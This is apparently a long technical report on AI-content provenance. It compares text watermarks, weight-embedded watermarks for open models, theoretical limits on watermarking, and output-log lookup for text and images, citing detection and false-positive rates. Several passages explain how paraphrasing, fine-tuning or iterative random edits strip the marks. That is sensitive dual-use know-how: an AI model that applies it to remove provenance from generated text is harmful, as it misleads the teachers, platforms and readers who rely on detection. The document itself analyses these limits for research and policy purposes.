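On prose, changing the seed mattered about as much as adding the watermark. On Llama, a second unmarked run differed from the first in perplexity by 1.5%, more than the marked run did. The users' complaint about code has slightly more support. Gemma's pass rate didn't fall, but Llama's fell by 3.1 points, and the margin of error extended just past the allowed drop of five points. An earlier study found that a green-list watermark on every token lowers the share of working programs, and that marking only the high-entropy tokens avoids most of that loss. Which of these results apply to Claude depends on settings that Anthropic hasn't published.

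The larger problem with code is detecting the mark. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked item scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance, and code scored 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the mark, because there was never a choice for the key to determine. The programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that code carries less of the mark, and the EU's code of practice exempts code snippets and anything under 200 tokens.

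Even for prose, the detector caught only 39% of unedited 200-token passages. That result comes from small models and a simple detector that averages g-values, and Google has also released a trained detector that may do better. OpenAI's figures for textGrain are roughly similar. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. Detection was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages with low detection rates, and its published results show gains where it did so.

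Uneven detection matters for fairness because a watermark detector can catch AI text in one language more often than in another. This differs from the familiar complaint about AI classifiers, which flag non-native English writers too often because those writers use more predictable wording. A watermark detector looks for a key rather than a style, so it doesn't have that reason to flag them.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

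A watermark stays readable after someone changes a few words or pastes marked passages into a longer human text, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Rewriting by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation by another tool generally destroys it. This evidence contradicts complaints that the mark is easy to remove or impossible to escape. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own marks in similar terms, and both add that a thoroughly rewritten text may no longer deserve the label "AI-generated".

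The strongest evidence for the mark is that it can survive rewriting by people. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* tested the green-list design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had introduced earlier. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector still found the mark once it had read 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original, and a long enough text contains enough of them to reveal the mark. But 800 tokens is about 600 words, which is too much to expect from a post on X, though not from an essay. The green-list design also gives a stronger signal than the distortion-free marks that Google and Anthropic use, so those marks may need more text. Anthropic hasn't published a figure.

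People who use AI as an editor worry that their own writing will end up watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office could write a release itself, ask Claude to tidy or translate it, and end up with an AI signature on the document. Anthropic says the mark is only in words Claude chooses. A grammar check changes a handful of words, which may be too few to detect. A translation carries the mark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of it.

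Anthropic says a detected mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so it is little help to a teacher who wants to know whether a student did the thinking. Nobody has published how often lightly edited human text triggers a deployed system's detector.

### False alarms

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* shows that in practice the z-score often fails to protect human writers from false accusations. A formula like the one above usually holds on average over all the keys a company might have picked, but the company picks one and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, as advertised, but a company with an unlucky key wrongly flags 10% of human text.

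The tests covered 1,000 keys for each scheme. textGrain's average false-positive rate stayed near the intended 1%, but some keys had rates well above that. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so the researchers had to rebuild it from the company's technical report.

The SynthID detector that companies are likely to use avoids this problem by calibration. Its owner sets the threshold so that only 1% of a collection of unmarked text scores above it. Every key failed on Python code, which differs from such a collection. Across tests that included SynthID on Python code and Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages, the actual false positive rate could exceed 40% in the worst cases. So watermarks work poorly on code, because the detector misses most marked code and may flag unmarked code if its owner calibrated it on prose.

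The company can correct for unlucky keys by choosing two numbers that add up to no more than the false-positive rate it wants and using their product as the threshold. For a target of 1%, it could choose 0.5% and 0.5%, and the detector would then flag a text only if chance would produce a score that high no more than 0.0025% of the time. The 200-token passage with 130 green tokens would just qualify for a flag, and the half-replaced version would fall far short. The detector therefore misses some watermarked texts, and the method doesn't work for detectors that rely on calibration, including SynthID's.

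### Who can read the mark

SynthID-Text's code is open source, so anyone can run the detector. But without Google's key, it computes the wrong g-values and scores Gemini's text the same as any other text. Detecting the watermark therefore requires the operator's cooperation, as adding it does. Anthropic's key can't detect Gemini's watermark, even though both companies use the same method.

The companies have given the public much more access to their detectors for pictures and sound than to those for text. Quartz (2026) describes Google's checks for images, video and audio in Search and Chrome, which add to the one in the Gemini app. Opace (2026), a digital agency that tracks these tools, found that Google's public check still didn't accept text on October 30. OpenAI's public page takes audio files and PDFs as well as images, and Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* page reads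 only the credentials attached to files.

| Company | Text mark | Where it applies | Who can check text | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | no public check | images, audio, video |
| Anthropic | version of SynthID-Text | worldwide, by default | approved organisations | credentials in files |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers | approved research institutions | images, audio, PDFs |

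Anthropic's list of organisations eligible to use its detector includes regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI's list is narrower and focuses on people studying the technology. A business that pays OpenAI to mark its text doesn't get access to the detector for that mark. A reader with a suspicious email can't use any of the text detectors.

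Cryptographers have proposed several ways out. One is the signature-based design of Fairoze and colleagues, which anyone can check but modest rewriting can break.

Oblivious detection lets a verifier check a text for a watermark without showing the text to the company or learning the company's secret key. To do this, the two run a cryptographic protocol together. A newspaper could check a leaked document this way. The protocol takes far more computation than an ordinary check, and the company still has to answer every request.

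In attribute-based detection, the company hands out limited keys. A school's key might work only on text from the consumer chatbot, while a regulator's might work on everything. Holders could check text on their own while their keys were valid. The company would have to decide who qualifies, issue the keys and withdraw them when they leak. It would also have to ensure that keys for reading the mark can't be used to forge it.

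Nemecek and colleagues make a simpler request, for a detector that reports its score and error rates instead of only yes or no. A score would let outsiders measure how well the mark survives editing and how often the detector flags edited human text. Milis and colleagues found that it would also help forgers. Giving scores only to accredited testers, which Nemecek and colleagues also mention, seems the best compromise. It would at least end the present arrangement, in which the company sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and rules on complaints. A person wrongly accused of using Claude can currently contest the result only with Anthropic's tool.

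The complaint about surveillance also depends on keys. Anthropic says its mark and key contain nothing about users, and the published SynthID-Text method carries no message. But a company could give every customer a different key and then check which key fits a leaked text, with no visible change in the text. No outside test can show whether a company does this, so Anthropic can't disprove the complaint by releasing more output, and its critics can't prove it. An auditor could settle the question by inspecting how the company creates, assigns and stores its keys, as auditors do in other areas of security, but so far no auditor has that access.

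## Do watermarks work when anyone can download the model?

A sampling watermark is present only if whoever runs the model applies it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with any sampling software they like. Ordinary sampling software has no watermarking step, so users get unmarked text without having to remove anything or even know that watermarks exist.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) points out that a thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. In both cases, the developer must change the weights before they leave its control, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text.

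### Putting a signal into the weights

**Distillation.** The developer adds a sampling watermark to its original model, the teacher, and trains a copy, the student, to imitate the teacher's marked output. With enough training, the student comes to prefer green tokens without any sampling code. But it learns the rule imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the exact one. *OpenMarkX* tried this with Llama-3-8B and reported an AUROC of 0.99 for the teacher's text and 0.84 for the student's. A rule that depended on two preceding tokens instead of one was much harder to learn, and the student scored 0.54, barely better than chance. OpenMark, the method proposed in the same work, trains the model and the detector together, so that the detector looks for what the model learned. It caught 92% of 200-token passages at 1% false positives.

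**GaussMark.** This method needs no training. The developer picks some of the model's weights and adds a small random number to each. These random numbers, ξ, have standard deviation σ and serve as the secret key. To check a text, the verifier works out how the original model's probability of producing it would change if each of those weights moved slightly. The resulting list of sensitivities is the gradient, g. The random changes made some texts more probable and others less, and the marked model tends to write the ones that became more probable, so for its text g should line up with ξ:

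ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom rescales the sum so that ψ follows a standard bell curve for text written independently of the key. Flagging text with ψ above 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. As with the z-score, that rate holds only on average over possible keys.

**MarkTune.** Adding more noise strengthens GaussMark's signal but worsens the writing. To ease that trade-off, *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) adds the noise and then keeps training the model. Training rewards text with a high ψ and penalizes drift from good writing, represented by human text or by a stronger model. The usual penalty, for drifting from the original model, would work directly against the watermark. On 200-token news passages written by Qwen3-4B, detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from 79% with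 GaussMark to 96% with MarkTune, and perplexity was slightly lower.

SynthID-Text reached 99% in the same test, far above the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured at that length. One likely reason is that the MarkTune test had a model without chat training continue news articles, which leaves the model more choice at each step than answering a question does. Most tests of weight-embedded marks use similar material, so their percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting what a verifier would catch.

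*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a language model by changing only its last layer, a matrix U that turns the model's internal state, h, into a logit for every token. The method replaces U with U + ΔW, so the logits become Uh + ΔWh, and the extra term acts as a green-list bonus. ΔW contains a fixed set of green lists, and h determines how much weight each list gets. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a reworded passage should still favour many of the same tokens.

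The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the original. One version flags a text that is at least 100 times as probable under the marked model. In a 64-token text, that requires each token to be about 7% more probable on average. The threshold also limits false positives to 1% on the original model's own output, but not on human writing. The original gives each flagged text at most a hundredth of the marked model's probability, and the marked model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the original writes flagged texts at most 1% of the time.

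**WoE.** Mixture-of-experts models split some of their layers into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. WoE uses a secret seed to choose three experts and one green list, which covers a quarter of the vocabulary. The developer trains only those three experts to favour tokens on that list. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates.

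To check a text, the developer runs it through the marked model and records where the router selects the marked experts. Suppose it selects them at 100 positions, and the original model would have put a green token after 25 of them on average. If the text has green tokens after 40, the excess of 15 divided by the standard deviation of about 4.3 gives a score of about 3.5. Across eight models, the method detected 92.5% of 300-token passages at a 1% false positive rate, but only about half of 100-token passages.

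### What a verifier has to hold

| Method | What the developer changes | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | the model's weights, by training | the green-list key |
| OpenMark | the model's weights, by training | the detector trained with the model |
| GaussMark, MarkTune | some weights, by adding noise (MarkTune then trains further) | the original model and the random numbers |
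| OpenStamp | the last layer | the original and marked models |
| WoE | three experts | the original and marked models and the secret seed |

Anyone who has the original model can run it and get unmarked text, so for the schemes in the last three rows, publishing everything a verifier needs would let people avoid the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore have the developer keep the original last layer private and offer detection as an online service. A school could then check an essay only if the developer was still running the service, perhaps years after losing interest in the model. They also note that OpenStamp can't mark a model whose original weights are already public.

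A distilled watermark is easier to share because the verifier needs only a key and doesn't have to run a model. But publishing a green-list key also lets other people forge the watermark.

The detector's false positive rate also depends on the text used to calibrate it. When te Lintelo and colleagues set their threshold using only the original model's output, the detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human text on one model instead of the intended 1%. They now calibrate on four kinds of unmarked text, including human writing and the output of a fine-tuned model related to the marked one, and use the strictest of the four thresholds. This brought the average false positive rate on human text back to 1% across the eight models.

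### Ordinary reuse

People download models partly to change them. They quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. They prune it by setting some weights to zero, merge it with a related model, or fine-tune it on their own data. They may do any of this without trying to remove a watermark.

The clearest measurements for OpenStamp come from a preprint by Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027), *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They watermarked Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, modified each in three ways, and had the models continue news articles for 64 tokens. Each modified model wrote 250 test passages, and each unmodified one wrote 500. The detector used the 100-times threshold throughout. For fine-tuning they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

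| Change after release | Llama-2-7B: marked text caught | Mistral-7B: marked text caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| INT8 quantization | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| 500 steps of LoRA on web text | 28.8% | 11.6% |

Quantization and pruning had little effect on the watermark, but fine-tuning hid most of it. Although the marked layer stayed fixed, training changed the layers that feed into it. The fine-tuned models were also slightly better at predicting a set of reference texts, so by that measure hiding the mark didn't reduce their quality.

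Some signal remained after fine-tuning. The AUROC was still 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, so marked text usually scored above unmarked text but below the fixed threshold. Testing a longer passage, or several posts from the same account, might recover some of the lost detection. The detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked passages per model, but the original models wrote those passages, so the result is weak evidence about human writing. The paper also derives a formal upper limit on the share of marked text that a detector misses, but the limit was 100% in all eight cases, which is uninformative.

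*OpenMarkX* explains why fine-tuning does so much damage to a watermark. Ordinary text contains green and red tokens in their natural proportions, so a model trained on it gradually loses its preference for green. Training on watermarked text left the signal in place. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents is therefore likely to weaken the watermark, even if it doesn't know the watermark is there.

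Fine-tuning may also weaken a watermark most in the kind of text people most often use the model to write. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, as developers do to turn a raw model into a chatbot. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenStamp's detector still caught every news passage but only 70% of answers to instructions. For a distilled green list watermark, the figures were 95% and 9%.

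OpenMark's training includes a penalty meant to make the mark harder to unlearn, and this helps a little. After 1,500 steps of further training on mathematics problems, its detector caught 17% of passages, compared with at most 8% for earlier methods. When the marked model was merged half and half with the unmarked original, the figures were 28% and at most 14%. A verifier who misses more than 80% of a model's output, as in the mathematics test, can still conclude almost nothing from a negative result.

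WoE does better. Te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned two watermarked models on web text for 1,000 steps and did the same with versions carrying two older watermarks.

| Mark | OLMoE: before | OLMoE: after | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: before | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| GaussMark, adapted | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| Distilled green list | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |

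GaussMark was designed for models without experts, so this comparison uses the WoE team's own adaptation. The team didn't test OpenStamp, and its results can't be compared with the 28.8% and 11.6% above because the models, passage lengths and training settings all differ. Both studies found that quantization does little damage to the watermarks and fine-tuning does a lot.

### Deliberate removal

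It is hard to remove the mark directly without damaging the model. An attacker who knows WoE's method but not its seed can remove the mark by disabling every expert that might carry it, but in tests this lowered the model's benchmark scores by 5.3 to 6.0 percentage points and more than doubled its perplexity. Three methods of identifying the marked experts from the weights alone failed. Replacing OpenStamp's marked layer with a new one left the model with a perplexity of 352 after 800 million tokens of training, compared with 15 before the replacement.

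An attacker has little reason to go to that trouble when ordinary fine-tuning hides most of the signal and may improve the model. Fine-tuning also makes intent hard to judge, because a verifier who finds a weakened watermark can't tell whether a hoaxer was trying to hide it or a hospital was training the model on its own reports.

### The impossibility argument

Better engineering might produce a mark that survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that there is a limit to what any watermark can do, wherever it sits and however secret its key. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark has to withstand only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

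- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that it can tell whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, reasonably quickly.

The proof depends on the attacker's goal. A student with a watermarked essay can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the original.

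An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly making small random changes to the marked text, keeping each change only if the new version is at least as good. The final text is therefore no worse than the original. After enough rounds, it is effectively a random draw from the good answers to the prompt, and the odds of getting any one answer depend only on how the changes are made, not on the starting text or the secret key. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags at most about 1% of texts that are independent of its key, so it almost certainly won't flag this one.

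The argument applies both to marks in the weights and to marks added during sampling, because it doesn't depend on how the mark got into the text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the watermarking method.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a practical version on three text watermarks. For the green-list mark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to flag the text even at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts from before and after, and rated the originals only slightly better.

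They expect the balance to keep shifting towards the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user keeps adding conditions to a request until only one good answer meets them all. A model capable enough to find that answer has no choices left in which to embed a watermark.

#### Do the assumptions hold?

The most direct reply is *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), which tested both assumptions. If a long series of changes produced a random good answer, nobody could tell which text it had started from. In 4,555 tests on texts with up to 1,000 rounds of changes, language models were given an altered text and two possible starting points. They picked the right one every time, though stronger models were needed for the cases that confused the first model.

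Automated judges of quality also did poorly. The best one scored 77% against human judgments on a measure that combines missed and mistaken approvals, and those errors build up over hundreds of steps. Full attacks on three watermarks removed the mark 26% of the time on average. The rate fell to about 10% when counting only text that people judged to be as good as before.

Some good answers may also be unreachable from others through small edits that preserve quality. Their example is a request for a story, where *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be excellent responses. Changing one into the other a few words at a time would produce muddled versions along the way, which the quality check would reject.

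These results are stronger evidence against the attack than against the theorem. The 10% is an average over 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, and the most successful combination still worked 49% of the time after human review. Ten volunteers did the review, reading at most 20 texts per combination. The tracing test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text can be traceable to its source after losing its watermark. The models traced every text to its source even though a quarter of the attacks had removed the mark. Harel-Canada and colleagues also expect that better models might judge quality well enough to make the attack work.

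The attacker's quality standards also matter. The theorem is about removing a mark without any loss of quality, but a spammer would readily accept some loss.

Both sides leave room for weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues think can still make cheating less convenient and trace exact copies.

### Rewriting by an unmarked model

The theorem assumes that the attacker's own tools are weaker than the model under attack. Otherwise, as Harel-Canada and colleagues explain, the attacker could ignore the marked text and write a fresh answer. Good open-weight models let many people do this, and they affect closed models too. OpenAI can mark every word ChatGPT writes, but it can't control what someone does to those words afterwards with a downloaded model.

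The rewriter doesn't have to be especially good, since rephrasing a page is easier than writing it. In the WoE tests, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family reworded watermarked passages, and detection fell from 95% to 35% for one source model and from 92% to 57% for the other. The meaning mostly survived, with a similarity score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

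How much of a watermark survives rewriting depends heavily on the method and on how thorough the rewriting is. In the MarkTune tests by Zhao and colleagues, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99% to 58% after light rewriting and to 7% after heavy rewriting. Detection of MarkTune fell from 96% to 85% and 25%, respectively. OpenStamp, which uses meaning-based lists, detected 91% of reworded passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B. OpenMark detected 32% after one rewrite and 17% after three.

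A watermarked model used to rewrite text would leave its own watermark, just as Claude marks a translation of somebody else's text. If every capable model were watermarked, rewriting would replace one company's watermark with another's, and a verifier with access to all the detectors could still tell that AI was involved. But a single unmarked model that can paraphrase competently is enough to defeat this, and many such models are already on people's computers, where no developer can recall or update them.

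### Why would a developer mark its weights?

The developer bears the burdens of watermarking, including a small loss of quality. WoE lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points on average, though by 1.8 points on code, and raised perplexity by 14%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that a distilled mark in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept scores on three standard benchmarks within about two points of the unmarked model's. The developer also has to keep the original weights secret indefinitely and, for most methods, run at least one large model for every text someone wants to check. Users who dislike the mark can download a rival's model, which is easier than leaving Claude was for the customers who objected to Anthropic's watermark.

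Watermarks mostly benefit people other than the developer, such as teachers, platforms and readers. The developer gets evidence about its own property. WoE, for example, is designed to let a company recognise text from its stolen weights. The watermark also passes to models trained on the stolen model's output. Detectors caught 79% to 81% of the text from these models, and flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of the text from models trained on an unmarked model's output.

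A mark can also help identify which model wrote a text. *OpenMarkX* put a different mark in each of three models and ran every detector on every model's text. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's output and at most 1.3% of the others'. That would be useful to a developer that restricts how people use its model or wants to show that a harmful text came from elsewhere. A laboratory that lets anyone do anything with its weights has less use for this, and might even prefer that nobody could trace a scam back to its model.

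Developers usually have more incentive to watermark closed models, in case someone steals them, than to watermark open ones for the public's benefit. Legal duties on developers and on the sites that host models could change that.

In practice, researchers have added the watermarks. Bakshi and colleagues published watermarked versions of four popular open models to encourage developers to do the same, but the models' own developers were not involved. Neither Bakshi's team nor te Lintelo's names a major open-weight release whose developer put a text watermark in the weights. Google watermarks the text its Gemini chatbot writes, but Nemecek and colleagues could turn SynthID-Text on or off when they ran its open-weight Gemma model.

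## What can the generator's own records of its output show?

An operator that stores its model's output can later recognise that content without having marked it. Rewording a text with another model often removes a watermark, but the operator can still compare the reworded text with its stored copy.

For log lookup, the operator saves each output or a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the content. When a verifier submits an item, the operator's software searches the log for the closest record and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold the operator chose.

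The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that changes completely if anything in the file changes. It almost never matches the wrong file. But Collomosse and Parsons (2024) point out in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* that two pictures must agree on every pixel value to share a hash. A social network breaks the match when it recompresses a picture, so a useful log needs a search that tolerates small changes.

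### Searching for text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewords whole paragraphs and can reorder their sentences, and used it to evade existing detectors. They then tested log lookup as a defence, using two kinds of search.

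One kind compares meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. If y′ is the vector of the submitted text and y₁ to y_N are the vectors in the log, then

score = the largest value, over all i, of (y′ · yᵢ) / (‖y′‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

The score is 1 for an exact copy and usually lower for a paraphrase. The other kind compares wording. It searches with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that matches shared words and gives rare words more weight. It then measures how many words the submitted text shares with the best result.

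The table shows detection of 300-token answers from GPT2-XL at a 1% false positive rate, before and after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. The log held 9,000 answers from three models. DetectGPT looks for statistical signs of AI writing. OpenAI has since withdrawn its classifier.

| Method | Original text caught | Reworded text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Log lookup by wording | 100% | 95.2% |
| Log lookup by meaning | 100% | 75.4% |
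| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |

Matching by wording probably worked better than matching by meaning because paraphrases tend to keep names and technical terms, and because many answers to the same question mean nearly the same thing.

Krishna and colleagues then searched two much larger logs, each with 15 million texts from one model. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 97.3% of paraphrases in the log of book-like text and 80.4% in the log of Wikipedia-like text, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with a million records. They reset the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, so the larger logs led to more missed paraphrases instead of more false positives.

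Log lookup needs less text than a watermark does. It detected fewer than 25% of paraphrased passages at 20 tokens, but the detection rate began to level off at about 50 tokens. Lookup also works where few other wordings were possible, so a log can recognise copied code that carries almost no watermark. Very short or predictable outputs are still a problem, because a person could easily have written the same thing.

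Log lookup doesn't become less accurate as models improve. Unlike a classifier, it only tests whether a text resembles something in the log, so Krishna and colleagues argue that it isn't subject to proofs that AI text can't be detected.

Repeated paraphrasing makes a text harder to find in the generator's logs. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log lookup by 75%, though it was unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning.

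The experiment was also small compared with a real service. ChatGPT was getting about two billion visits a month in 2023, more than a hundred times the number of records in either large log. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing a month of its output would have taken only about 5 terabytes. But they expected that only a provider with its own database could test the method on a billion records, because generating that many responses would have cost outsiders about $1 million.

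### Searching for pictures

For pictures, operators can use perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly. PDQ, a fingerprinting algorithm from Meta, shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 grayscale pixels, measures the broad patterns and reduces them to 256 bits. The fingerprints of two copies of the same picture differ in few bits, while those of unrelated pictures differ in about half. Newer methods use a neural network to turn the picture into a vector, much as search by meaning does with text.

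In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared 21 such methods for images on a registry of 98,985 product catalogue pictures. They altered 2,000 of the pictures in many ways and searched for the originals, with a threshold that allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. The best method found 75.5%, but its training data is licensed only for non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely deploy found 65.0%.

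Every method worked well after compression and resizing, but cropping was harder. When the crop kept 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while a small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, did so 91% of the time. No method did well when the picture was only part of a larger one. When the picture was placed inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first 18% of the time. The tests used product photos, so the rates for AI images may differ.

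An operator that uses both fingerprints and watermarks should fingerprint each file after watermarking it. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their own records.

### Large logs and false matches

A bigger log gives each submitted item more chances to match the wrong record. If p is the probability that one comparison produces a false match, and N is the number of records, then

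chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

Suppose p is one in a billion.

| Records searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |

According to Collomosse and Parsons, who work at Adobe, the company fingerprints many millions of images a day from its image generator, Firefly, so that it can recover credentials that have been stripped from them. At ten million images a day, the log would reach a billion records in 100 days.

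The threshold behind the 75.5% figure would be far too loose for such a log. It produces a false match in about 1% of searches of a registry of 100,000 pictures, but about 100 false matches per search in a log of a billion. Keeping the error at 1% in the larger log would require a false-match probability of one in 100 billion per comparison, and Kazempourradi and colleagues didn't have enough data to measure even one in a billion. Stricter thresholds also miss more copies. A threshold ten times stricter lowered detection from 61.2% to 57.1% for the small DINOv2 model. Some 64-bit fingerprints had no usable threshold at that level, because even identical fingerprints weren't strong enough evidence.

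The formula assumes that every comparison is equally likely to go wrong, but in practice, false matches cluster among near-copies. The catalogue contained many of these, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models. With each one counted as a separate item, no method caught more than 24% of altered copies at 1% false positives. An image generator's log also contains many near-copies because people often ask for several versions of a picture. Confusing two versions doesn't matter to a verifier who only wants to know whether the operator's system made the picture, but it could lead an investigator to the wrong account.

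A second, slower check on the best candidates might help. Adobe runs each candidate pair through another neural network, a step Collomosse and Parsons consider essential for excluding false matches at scale. Kazempourradi and colleagues instead checked whether small details line up between the two pictures, but this did not improve detection at the same false-match rate.

Searching fewer records is simpler. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only records from the weeks when students were working on an assignment. A fact-checker who knew which day a hoax picture was made could search ten million records instead of billions, which would cut the error in the table to 1%.

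### Human work in the log

Some false matches occur because a language model has reproduced text from its training data, not because of chance. If a model outputs the Gettysburg Address, for example, the log contains Lincoln's words as an output. Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data as well, so that the operator can recognise reproduced text.

People's own work can enter the log in a similar way. If a writer asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the output is almost entirely the writer's. The chatbot may change too few words for a watermark to be detected, but a log search would match the whole essay. Someone could also upload a real news photograph to an image generator, ask for a slight change in brightness, and then use the log as false proof that the photograph is AI-made.

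The time of the log entry can expose that trick if the photograph was circulating before then. An operator could also leave outputs that mostly repeat what the user supplied out of the log. Adobe trains its fingerprint to ignore resizing and compression but react to editing, which helps with substantial edits but not with a change in brightness.

### Who can search the logs?

Operators keep records of their generators' output, but the tools that search them are mostly internal. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy". These tools build on similar ones for ChatGPT images. The paper gives no detection or false-positive rate. OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* also lists internal tools for assessing whether its products made a video or audio clip. OpenAI discontinued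 the Sora product in April 2026.

A picture that has lost its watermark and credentials gets no result on OpenAI's public checking page, even if OpenAI still has a copy. People outside the company therefore depend on OpenAI to search its logs and report honestly what it finds.

### Privacy

Log lookup requires the operator to keep what its users made, which may include medical letters or private pictures. Even a search service that never displays the records can reveal something about them. Someone who suspects that a colleague used a chatbot to write a complaint could check by submitting it. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting access to trusted users such as teachers, answering only yes or no, limiting the number of searches, and removing personal details.

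The operator also learns what verifiers are investigating. Fritz raises this problem for credentials stored on a company's server, where the host can see who is checking which content. Checking a leaked document against an AI company's log would likewise reveal the document to the company. Oblivious watermark detection avoids this. *VOW* (2026), which proposes such a design, argues that auditors should also be able to verify the provider's answer themselves, which ordinary log lookup doesn't allow.

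Storing only fingerprints protects users only partly. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that rebuilt recognisable images from PDQ and two other fingerprints, so a leaked log could still expose users. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes encrypting the fingerprints in a way that lets computers search them without decrypting them, and having several parties run the database together. This would protect the log better, but it would require much more computation and wouldn't reduce false matches.

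The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) treats logging as optional and not sufficient on its own. Companies that sign the code and keep logs may record only outputs, must let users control what is logged and for how long, and must delete the records once they have served their purpose. Their detection services must also delete whatever a verifier uploads as soon as the check is done. Where feasible, the code encourages these services to accept a derivative of the content that doesn't reveal its meaning. A fingerprint computed on the verifier's own computer might qualify if it couldn't be reversed.

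These protections are reasonable for ordinary users, but they also help a hoaxer, who can switch logging off. A log kept for only 30 days might be enough to check a viral picture, but it would be useless in a court case two years later. A log that kept only encrypted fingerprints for a fixed period, with no way to opt out, would catch more, but it would be hard to reconcile with the control the code gives users.

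### Open-weight models

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't keep a log that anyone else can search, so a failed search of every company's log doesn't show whether such a model made the content.

Log lookup helps when someone uses a downloaded model to reword ChatGPT's text, since the reworded text may still match ChatGPT's log. But if the downloaded model writes the text itself, the log has no record to match.

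Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the model and return the output. These companies could keep logs just as OpenAI can. A host also knows which version of a model it ran, so its log could identify a fine-tuned variant that would be hard to recognise from the text alone. A company that only rents out computers doesn't necessarily see what its customers generate, so it may not be able to log it.

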